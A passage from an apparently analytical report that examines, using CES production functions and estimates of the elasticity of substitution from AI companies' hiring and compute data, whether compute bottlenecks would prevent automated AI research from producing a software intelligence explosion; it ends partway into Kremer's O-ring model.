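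The model may leave out the quality of experiments. If a brilliant researcher simply counts as a hundred ordinary ones, that raises research labor (L) but not the ceiling. If the researcher also learns twice as much from each experiment, that has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments (K), which doubles the ceiling. Better researchers plausibly do both. But eight guesses about human talent are weak evidence of how far experiments can improve, and there must be some limit to how much anyone can learn from a given run.

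Davidson also judges values of ρ by the maximum speed of AI progress they imply. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these imply maximum speeds of roughly 2 to 100 times the present pace. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. AI researchers have told him that with abundant labor they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, optimize every part of the software and come up with much better ideas, whereas a washing machine factory has few such options.

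Davidson's intuition about the maximum speed is a judgment about something nobody has observed. The maximum speed also depends on the weight on compute, so someone who shares his intuition can still hold that σ is low by assuming that compute matters less at the start. Davidson also says that a skeptic could accept a low maximum speed.

His last argument is that there are several routes to better AI, and only one has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design better ones, build better software around existing models or use models to generate training data. The CES function assumes that every input is needed, but a company can choose a route that makes good use of abundant labor.

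Oberfield and Raval's formula shows when this would be enough. Suppose σ within each route is 0.4 and ε, the ease of switching between routes, is 3. If the routes differ in their need for compute about as much as American factories differ in their need for capital, so that χ is 0.1, total σ is 0.66. If χ is 0.5, total σ is 1.7. So the argument works if some routes need hardly any compute and can advance AI about as far as the others. Davidson lists candidates but has no measurements of either quantity.

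He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between 0.83 and 1. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent, and calls the numbers very tentative. He defines such an explosion as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Such an increase would take over ten years if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, as Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024. A maximum speed of six times the present pace would therefore rule out an explosion, but the maximum of 32 times at ρ = −0.2 would not.

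Davidson believes that within his range of ρ, compute would matter little until labor had grown about 100,000-fold. This is too optimistic at the lower end of that range. If labor grows 1,000-fold and the two inputs have equal weights, the output elasticity of labor is 0.5 at ρ = 0 but only 0.2 at ρ = −0.2. Research would be much faster than today in both cases, but at an elasticity of 0.2, growth could keep accelerating only if λ were more than five times 1 − φ. His forecast therefore depends heavily on a separate argument that the supply of experiments would not stay fixed.

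### Better software makes experiments cheaper

A company uses research compute to run experiments. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train an experimental model of a given capability with half the compute, and so run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Davidson points out that labor and experiments would then grow together, whereas Epoch AI's argument depends on one of them staying fixed.

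In the equation, the number of experiments is now A × K. Once AI copies do nearly all the work, labor is A × K_inf/c. Because F has constant returns to scale, multiplying both inputs by A multiplies research effort by A:

F(AK, A K_inf/c) = A × F(K, K_inf/c)

Hardware is fixed, so the last factor does not change. The speed of progress is then proportional to A^(φ + λ), and growth is explosive if φ + λ > 1, regardless of σ. Even if labor and experiments were perfect complements (σ = 0), neither would hold back the other, because their ratio would stay constant.

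This is the strongest reply to Epoch AI because it does not depend on any estimate of σ. It does assume that experiments get cheaper as fast as AI researchers do. Suppose instead that the number of experiments grows with A^κ, where κ (kappa) is between zero and one. Whitfill and Wu's model has no such exponent, but adding one makes the disagreement easier to see. If σ is below one, the slower-growing input sets the pace in the long run, and the condition for explosive growth becomes

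φ + κλ > 1

This condition reduces to Davidson's result at κ = 1 and to the original condition, φ > 1, at κ = 0. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, growth is explosive only if κ is above 0.75, so experiments would have to get cheaper almost as fast as AI researchers do.

There are two reasons to expect κ to be below one. First, Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so similar inventions would save proportionally less compute in small experiments than in large models. Second, most experiments involve training a model, whereas an automated researcher is a trained model that only needs to be run. A technique that halves the compute needed to run models would make more automated researchers available but may do little for experiments. Progress could instead improve training more than running, in which case κ might exceed one and labor would become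 the slower-growing input.

### Do useful experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Skeptics can reply that a company needs experiments close in size to its largest models, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a big one. Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × K/K_tra

where K_tra is training compute. The factor x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from experiments with a thousandth of the compute of the largest training run, x is 1,000.

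Suppose a company has a third as much compute for experiments as for training, so it can run 33 experiments at 1 percent of the size of its largest run. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, each experiment produces a better model, but so does the largest run. An experiment at 1 percent of that run's size uses as many chips as before, so the company can still run only 33. Algorithmic efficiency therefore cancels out of the formula, and κ is zero. With σ below one, an explosion again requires φ > 1.

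Whitfill and Wu note that x affects this condition only if it grows. If AI researchers learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, as Davidson expects, E increases on the same hardware, just as it would if experiments of a given size needed less compute. Some extrapolation already works, since developers use scaling laws fitted to small models to plan large ones. But those laws predict the loss of a known design, and it is harder to predict whether a new design will keep its advantage at larger scales.

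Davidson also argues that the skeptics' position implies a slowdown in algorithmic progress that did not happen. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a bottleneck, progress should have slowed.

The argument has weight, but the history is ambiguous. The number of researchers also grew over those years, which may have made up for the loss of experiments. A single company could also raise its spending on experiments in step with its training budget, even as the world total fell behind. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from using old inventions at larger scale, so steady progress is weak evidence that researchers kept finding new ones at the same rate.

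Even if ideas must be tested in large experiments, researchers can speed up progress by choosing better ideas to test. Suppose one in ten ideas tested by the company with 33 large experiments a year works at scale. The company then gets about three improvements a year. If better researchers choose ideas so well that half of them work, it gets 16 or 17. With one idea per experiment, it can't get more than 33, so better judgment can speed up its progress at most tenfold.

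### What past inventions required

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at how much compute researchers used to develop successful ideas. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each, he added up the computation used for all the models trained in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

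Many of the 36 innovations needed little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the inventors trained all their models on a machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the innovations used a negligible amount. Several of these were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, so nobody had to train a model to check that the results were as good. Some innovations needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed hardware about 600 times as fast as the machine used for the Transformer.

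Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of them. This is evidence against the idea that discovery requires experiments near the frontier. The Transformer came out of small experiments, even though its benefits depend heavily on scale.

Barnett's evidence is weaker on how much compute is needed to test an idea at scale. Only some of the papers include large tests, and follow-up work often needs much more compute than the original. Barnett also counted only reported experiments, which leaves out failures and the earlier research that each innovation built on. His figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute people used, but the innovations could have required less, because researchers with fewer chips would have used them more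 carefully. He also gave every innovation the same weight, so the half that a compute cap would have blocked might have been worth more than the other half.

Among innovations that used a non-negligible amount of compute, the amount grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the increase. The increase would be expected if useful experiments had to grow with the largest models. But researchers who have more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to, and Barnett found that having more chips and running larger experiments are correlated. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, which is still a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used to train a leading model in 2025.

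Barnett's data thus suggest that κ is above zero but cannot show whether it is near one. They cover only the pre-training of models whose developers published their methods. Reinforcement learning experiments may have quite different requirements.

### Dividing research among many agents

Even with plenty of compute for experiments, a company might not be able to use all its AI researchers at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. AI systems have used around 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, about a researcher's working day. If expert-level systems need no more compute to run than present ones, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies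 employ.

In Whitfill and Wu's equation, λ accounts for duplicated effort but does not cap the speed of research. If λ is 0.8 and labor alone determines research effort, 10,000 times as many researchers make research about 1,600 times faster, and another 10,000-fold increase multiplies the speed by 1,600 again. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers the factory hires, it will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because people have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

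Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. This means the tools and methods for splitting up research, coordinating it and combining the results. An example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. Effective research is a Leontief function of research inputs and parallelization technology, so whichever is scarcer determines how much gets done.

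If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it improves more slowly than inputs grow but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell has no estimate of which case applies to AI research. He believes a lack of inputs has usually been the tighter limit in the past, when the number of researchers never grew as quickly as the number of AI copies could.

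AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with everything the others know and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large, one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. A lack of variety reduces this gain, since copies of the same system share the same blind spots. A hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than two people who think differently.

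Some steps also have to happen in sequence. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but calculations within each experiment still have to wait for earlier ones. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs now take three months or more. At four runs a year, each new model would need about 18 times the effective training compute of the last to reach Davidson's 100,000-fold increase within a year. Companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, though nobody knows how much they can gain this way.

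In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. He shows that capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it is fixed, capability stays finite however large the improvements become. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If capability A follows dA/dt = A × log(A), for instance, its growth rate keeps rising forever but A is finite on every date. Models in which dA/dt is a power of A exclude this case, because any exponent above one leads to infinity at a finite date. Progress that doesn't meet the conditions for infinite growth is therefore not necessarily slow or safe.

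### The state of the evidence in September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including Chan, Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan and colleagues think a software-driven explosion is possible and call for urgent preparation. They find "mixed evidence" on compute. They write that an explosion appears impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether experiments do. They base the first claim on Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ for near-frontier experiments, so it does not independently confirm that estimate.

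They are more optimistic about diminishing returns. They use a measure r, equal to λ/(1 − φ), which is above one exactly when φ + λ > 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, though the 90 percent interval extends below one in two of them. Averaging the central estimates of each exponent gives λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half.

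A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. Whitfill and Wu's model allows a λ of at most one. Compute grew rapidly in the years the estimates cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to research may have come from compute. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

Their calculation also leaves out experimental compute. If one adds it and keeps their exponents, growth accelerates only while the output elasticity of labor, s, is above 0.72. Under a Cobb–Douglas function, a weight on experimental compute of more than 0.28 prevents acceleration, unless experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.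 Those figures would help determine whether the weight is above 0.28.

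## What do data on AI companies' hiring and computing show?

The available data do not settle whether research labor and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. The first study of leading AI companies estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 using raw compute and about zero using the number of large experiments. Both estimates depend on a guess about how much compute the companies used for research.

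### What spending reveals

Outsiders cannot observe how much research an AI company produces, but they can learn something from how it divides its money. Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research effort, F(K, H), at the lowest cost. It pays a price r for each unit of experimental compute K and a wage w for each member of staff H, so it minimizes wH + rK. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar adds as much research effort whether it goes to staff or to compute, so the ratio of marginal products equals the ratio of prices. For a CES function with weight γ on compute, this means

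w/r = MP_H/MP_K = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (K/H)^(1/σ)

Taking logarithms and solving for compute per employee gives

ln(K/H) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ ln(w/r)

The first term on the right is a constant, so a plot of the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of the relative wage, for many companies or years, should show points along a line with slope σ. A regression estimates that slope by finding the best-fitting line. This method needs no measure of research output, but it assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix and that nothing else changes the ratio of compute to staff.

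Cost minimization also explains why an input's share of total cost equals its output elasticity. Prices are proportional to marginal products, so spending on each input is proportional to its marginal product times its quantity. With constant returns to scale, marginal product times quantity, summed over all inputs, equals total output. Hence

rK/(wH + rK) = (MP_K × K)/F

and the right side is the output elasticity of compute. Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. They add that if a company does not minimize its costs, the shares still reflect what the company believes about marginal products.

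The result gives a rough check on whether automated research could keep accelerating. With the exponents Chan and colleagues use, research can keep accelerating only while labor's output elasticity is above 0.72, unless experiments get cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If compute for research accounts for most of the rest, labor's output elasticity is also about a third, well below 0.72. Better figures are hard to get. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

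To estimate σ itself, one has to see how the mix of inputs changes when prices change.

### Four companies and eleven years

Whitfill and Wu estimated the regression with data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They assumed that AI systems did no research in these years, so they counted only human staff as cognitive labor. The regression has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the listed years add up to only 25.

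| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a financial data company | Includes sales and operations staff |
| Wage | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job postings, pay websites and news reports | All Anthropic and DeepSeek wages are estimates |
| Price of compute | Epoch AI's data on GPU rental prices, adjusted for speed | Which chips each company used is partly a guess |
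| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by year | Repeats the previous year's value if a company released no major model |
| Experimental compute | One third of training compute | Uses the same fraction for every company and year |

An error that stays constant over time does not affect the estimated elasticity. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay wherever they had only salary data. If the true figure is always 50 percent, the logarithm of the wage is off by a constant, which changes the intercept of the line but not its slope. They also gave each company its own intercept, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the estimate either.

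Errors that change over time affect the estimated slope. For example, if sales staff grew faster than research staff, compute per researcher rose more than the data indicate, and the true slope is steeper.

### Two estimates on opposite sides of one

Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). A 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 28 percent more compute per employee. When they simulated errors in the data, based on their judgment of how uncertain each variable was, the standard error rose to 0.66 and the 95 percent range was about 1.3 to 3.9, still above one.

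Their second model replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments, xK/K_tra, where K_tra is again training compute and x the gain from extrapolating from smaller experiments. With x fixed, the regression equation becomes

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln K_tra

Here the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with simulated errors. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

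Rough growth rates are enough to reproduce most of the disagreement. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. At the midpoints of these ranges, compute per employee grows 1.8-fold a year. If wages stay constant and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, wages grow 1.3-fold a year relative to the price of compute. σ is then ln 1.8 ÷ ln 1.3, or 2.2.

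In the second model, the price of a near-frontier experiment relative to the wage rises by a factor of 4.5/1.3, or 3.46, each year. The number of these experiments stays constant because experimental compute is always one third of training compute. The number of employees per experiment therefore grows 2.5-fold a year, and σ is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.46, or 0.74.

Both results follow from the fact that spending on compute grew faster than spending on staff. If compute gets cheaper and companies still spend relatively more on it, compute and labor appear to be substitutes. If experiments get more expensive and companies spend relatively more on them, experiments and labor appear to be complements. As long as experimental compute is a fixed fraction of training compute and near-frontier experiments become more expensive relative to wages, this simple calculation puts σ above 1 in the first case and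 below 1 in the second. The disagreement is therefore not evidence for either model over the other.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each model. The raw-compute model has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed greatly. This test is weaker than it seems because they calculated experimental compute from training compute. Any error in one is also in the other, which could shift the estimate even if the raw-compute model were correct.

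They repeated both regressions with other samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute price | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

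Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, so the first model no longer finds gross substitutes. The practical difference from one may be small, since with equal weights a σ of 0.89 allows research effort to rise about 300-fold before it reaches its ceiling. But changing how a single price is calculated moved the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, far more than the standard errors would suggest. The estimate from 2020 onward is also less than one standard error above one.

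### Experimental compute as a third of training compute

Because experimental compute is always a third of training compute, training compute is on both sides of the second regression equation. Subtracting it from both sides and rearranging gives

ln H = constant − σ ln(w/r) + σ ln K_tra

Experimental compute has dropped out of the equation, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount varies with the relative wage at a given level of training compute. The value of −0.10 means a 10 percent higher relative wage went with about 1 percent more staff. This might reflect how well researchers can replace experiments, but it might also reflect funding, since a company that has just raised money can hire more people and pay them better.

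In this equation, σ is the coefficient on training compute and, with a minus sign, on the relative wage. If σ were zero, neither would affect headcount, and companies in the model would have no reason to hire more people. But headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year. If growth in training compute explains this increase, the coefficient on training compute, which is σ in the model, is between about 0.4 and 0.8.

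Whitfill and Wu let the two coefficients differ, took σ from the one on the relative wage, and did not report the other. If σ were 0.6, labor and experiments would still be complements, but with equal weights, adding labor could increase research effort to at most 2.8 times its original level. If σ were zero, adding labor could not increase research effort at all.

The second regression explains 98 percent of the variation in compute per employee, compared with 86 percent for the first. The better fit is not strong evidence for the second model, because that model uses training compute to explain a quantity that Whitfill and Wu calculated from training compute.

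The fraction of one third comes from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI gives the reported figures as $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that is spread over several years in the accounts. It assumes the spread is two years and so estimates that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. It adds this to the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D), because it does not know how OpenAI separates the two categories.

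Only about a tenth of that paid for final training runs, which produced the released models. The rest went to work such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai using documents from their stock market listings.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final training |
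|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final training runs falls to 12.2 percent.

These findings conflict with the one-third assumption. Whitfill and Wu measured training compute from the final runs of released models, but applied a ratio based on OpenAI's much broader accounting category. In 2024, OpenAI spent 9.4 times as much on all other R&D compute as on final runs, which is 28 times the assumed ratio. Denain and Wu caution that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the difference in FLOP is probably smaller than the difference in spending, but it is unlikely to disappear.

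Even a 28-fold error in experimental compute would not change either estimate of σ if it were the same every year, but the ratio of experimental to final-run compute does change. OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Estimating experimental compute as a third of final-run compute would therefore give a lower figure for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably did more experimental computing for GPT-5.

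With the growth rates above, the ratio of experimental to training compute would have had to fall by more than 28 percent a year for the two values of σ to switch sides of 1. If the ratio rose, the correct value of σ is higher than calculated in the first model and lower in the second. No one has published the figures for earlier years needed to tell which way the ratio moved.

### Substitution or technical change?

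Perfect data would still leave a more general difficulty. Suppose that technical change makes a unit of compute or an employee more productive. Better software for managing experiments might do the first, and better programming tools the second. If a_K and a_H measure these productivities, research effort is F(a_K K, a_H H), and cost minimization gives

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln(a_K/a_H)

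No one can observe the last term. Companies may buy more compute per employee because compute has become cheaper, or because new methods have changed what each input can do. The economists Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed in 1978 that a single history of inputs, output and prices is not enough to separate these explanations. Economists therefore have to assume something about which input technical change favors and by how much.

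The table below shows how much this matters. Every row has compute per employee growing 1.8-fold a year and the relative wage growing 1.3-fold.

| Assumed yearly change in the productivity of compute relative to labor | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| Rises 47% | 1.5 |
| No change | 2.2 |
| Falls 60% | 0.5 |
| Falls 78% | 0.74 |

Whitfill and Wu's two models correspond to the second and fourth rows. In the first model, relative productivity never changes. In the second model, the number of useful experiments from each unit of compute falls as fast as training compute grows, so a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute means a 78 percent yearly fall. Choosing between the models therefore requires an assumption about technical change that the data on hiring and computing cannot test.

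Economists often assume that technical change favors one input at a steady rate, and estimate σ from fluctuations around the trend. This works poorly for AI companies because compute has become cheaper and training runs larger almost every year, which leaves few fluctuations. Another approach is to compare many producers that face different prices at the same time, as Oberfield and Raval did with factories. Whitfill and Wu studied only four companies, and allowed for lasting differences between them but not for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

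Hiring and computing can also affect prices. When AI companies expand, they compete for the same few researchers and raise their pay. A general improvement in research productivity could similarly raise both the value of researchers and the amount of compute each can use. Compute per employee and relative wages would then rise together even if compute and researchers could not replace each other.

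To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu also used only the part of the relative wage predicted by local pay for skilled workers. They argue that pay in a city affects a company's mix of inputs only through wages. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 with raw compute and 0.13 with near-frontier experiments. The first-stage F-statistic, which measures how well local pay predicts the relative wage, was 125 in the first model but 9.9 in the second, just below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of ten. The method also does not remove the effect of a trend in technical change that happened to coincide with rising local pay.

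The standard errors are also less reliable with only four companies. Whitfill and Wu allowed each company's errors to be correlated across years, but this standard correction needs many companies to work well. With so few, it tends to make estimates look more precise than they are. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### An earlier estimate from computer vision

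*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) measures output directly, which avoids assumptions about prices and cost minimization. It studies two computer vision tasks, classifying images and finding objects in them. Its main combined regression covers 136 models published between 2012 and 2021. Each model's output is how much it improved on the accuracy of earlier models that researchers commonly used for comparison.

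The study estimated how much compute each model used in training. Researcher quality was harder to measure, so the study trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' past records. The network had to compress the information about a paper's authors into a single number, which the study used as its measure of human capital.

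In one version of the combined regression, 1 percent more compute was associated with 0.145 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human capital with 0.278 percent faster progress. The cost-share result implies that a company minimizing its costs would then spend 34 percent of its budget on compute. This figure ranges from 29 to 44 percent across all versions of the regression, while equipment takes less than 20 percent of the budget in most American science and engineering. Labor's share would be 56 to 71 percent, much higher than the one third reported for salaries at AI companies, but even the top of that range is just below 0.72.

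These figures assume that σ is one. To test that assumption, Besiroglu and colleagues added the square of the difference between the logarithms of human capital, S, and compute, C:

log g = constant + γ log S + β log C + ½ργβ (log S − log C)²

Here g is the rate of progress, γ and β are the output elasticities of human capital and compute when ρ is zero, and ρ is the exponent of the CES function. If σ is one, ρ is zero and the squared term vanishes. If σ is below one, an unbalanced mix of researchers and compute produces less than the Cobb–Douglas function predicts. Re-estimating the equation on 10,000 random resamples of the data gave values of σ tightly clustered around one, and slightly above one for the tasks with the most data.

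The range is narrower than the data justify. The equation approximates the CES function accurately when σ is close to one, but it becomes unreliable when σ is far from one or the inputs are very unbalanced. The result also depends on the units, because measuring compute in thousands of FLOP instead of single FLOP changes the estimates of γ and β, and therefore the calculated ρ. Human capital has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge.

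The study also leaves out experimental compute, which went into the failed attempts and smaller tests that came before each published model. It counts only the compute used to train the published model itself. Its σ therefore describes how well a stronger team can make up for a smaller training run, not whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Strong teams may have had access to more compute, which makes it hard to separate the contributions of people and compute.

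The study has more observations than the one by Whitfill and Wu, and it includes a measure of output, which theirs lacks. Its finding makes a σ near one plausible for small academic and industrial projects of the 2010s. Applying that finding to companies that spend billions of dollars on compute requires much extrapolation.

### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

More recent figures come from a period when AI systems were already doing some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues report that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. This compute runs the AI systems that write code for OpenAI's own staff, so it is part of the company's inference compute for research.

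The amount of compute used for coding inference probably grew even faster than its share. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If research compute grew at the same rate, it increased 1.7-fold in six months, and the amount used for coding inference increased about 170-fold.

OpenAI did not give the share. It cannot have started above 1 percent, because it would then have passed 100 percent. It could have gone from 0.01 to 1 percent, or from 0.2 to 20 percent. If these were shares of all research spending, and OpenAI used each input until the last dollar spent on it was just worth spending, the cost-share result implies that the added inference raised research effort by about 1 percent in the first case and 22 percent in the second. Both figures leave out improvements in the models themselves. Cunningham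 and colleagues think the share of spending is probably still low.

The growth alone does not show that σ is high. Better models made a given amount of useful code cheaper, but, as with computers, new uses can raise an input's share of spending whatever the value of σ. Much of the new inference may also have replaced human programming. That would be substitution between two kinds of cognitive labor, and would not show whether labor can replace experiments.

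The growth does provide some evidence about which input was scarce. OpenAI could have used the same chips for experiments, so it presumably expected the extra coding work to be at least as valuable. If experiments had been the only bottleneck, more code would have been worth little. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. This suggests a shortage of labor had been limiting how many experiments they could set up. If so, adding labor would help for a while even if σ were zero, until chips became the limit again.

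OpenAI also expected overall progress to be slower than the growth in these measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. In its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI judged that none of them reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Estimating σ from the recent changes would require knowing how much compute went to coding inference and to experiments, how many researchers OpenAI employed, and what each input cost, but OpenAI has published a growth rate for only one of these.

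## How much does progress speed up when AI can do most research tasks but not all?

If AI did 80 percent of research tasks for free, research might become 25 times faster or no faster, depending on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks and on whether researchers can move to the remaining tasks. So far, AI has increased the amount of code companies write much more than the amount of work they finish.

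### Research as a collection of tasks

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled automation as a rising share of tasks that machines can do. In research, the tasks might include choosing a question, writing code, running an experiment and interpreting the result. A CES function combines them:

R = [average of r^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ)

where R is research output and r is the amount of work that goes into each task. Suppose researchers start out evenly spread over the tasks. AI then takes over a share β of the tasks and does unlimited work on them at no cost. If ρ is negative and all researchers stay where they are, output rises to the CES ceiling, here (1 − β)^(1/ρ) times its original level.

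But many researchers now have nothing to do. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − β) times as much work, and output rises by a factor of

(1 − β)^(1/ρ) × 1/(1 − β) = (1 − β)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

| σ between tasks | β = 0.8, staff stay | β = 0.8, staff move | β = 0.9, staff move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Leontief) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 12 | 62 | 366 |

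At β = 0.8, moving staff from automated tasks to the remaining ones puts five times as many people on each, which multiplies output by five at any σ. With Leontief tasks, this is the only gain. For example, a team with unlimited code makes no more progress if it still chooses experiments at the old pace, but it speeds up once its programmers help choose them. At σ = 0.5, plentiful work on some tasks partly makes up for scarce work on others, so output rises fivefold even before staff move. This equals Amdahl's limit for a job in which 80 percent of the work takes no time.

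Real companies probably fall between the two columns. A programmer who writes fast code for chips may be bad at choosing research directions. If only half of the freed researchers can do the remaining work, each remaining task gets three times as many people, and output triples with Leontief tasks and rises 15-fold at σ = 0.5.

These figures also assume unlimited AI labor. Tadepalli calculates what happens when it is limited. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, AI can do 80 percent of the tasks, and σ is 0.5. With AI labor equivalent to 10,000 researchers, the company gets as much done as 9,600 researchers could without AI. With AI labor equivalent to 100,000 researchers, it gets as much done as 21,600 could. No amount of AI labor can raise this above 25,000.

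If the AI labor is worth fewer than 4,000 researchers, spreading it over 80 percent of the tasks leaves too little for each task. Research is then more productive if people keep doing some of the tasks that AI can do, and total research capacity is human labor plus AI labor. The two are perfect substitutes until AI labor reaches the equivalent of 4,000 researchers, and gross complements beyond that. An economist who measured σ while AI labor was scarce would therefore miss the bottleneck.

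Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. Most public statistics cover only the share of tasks, and they often use a proxy for it, such as the share of code written by AI.

### When one bad step ruins the rest

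Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 allows even less substitution. It takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this model, each step in making a product has a quality q between zero and one, which one can think of as the chance that nobody makes a ruinous mistake. Expected output is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

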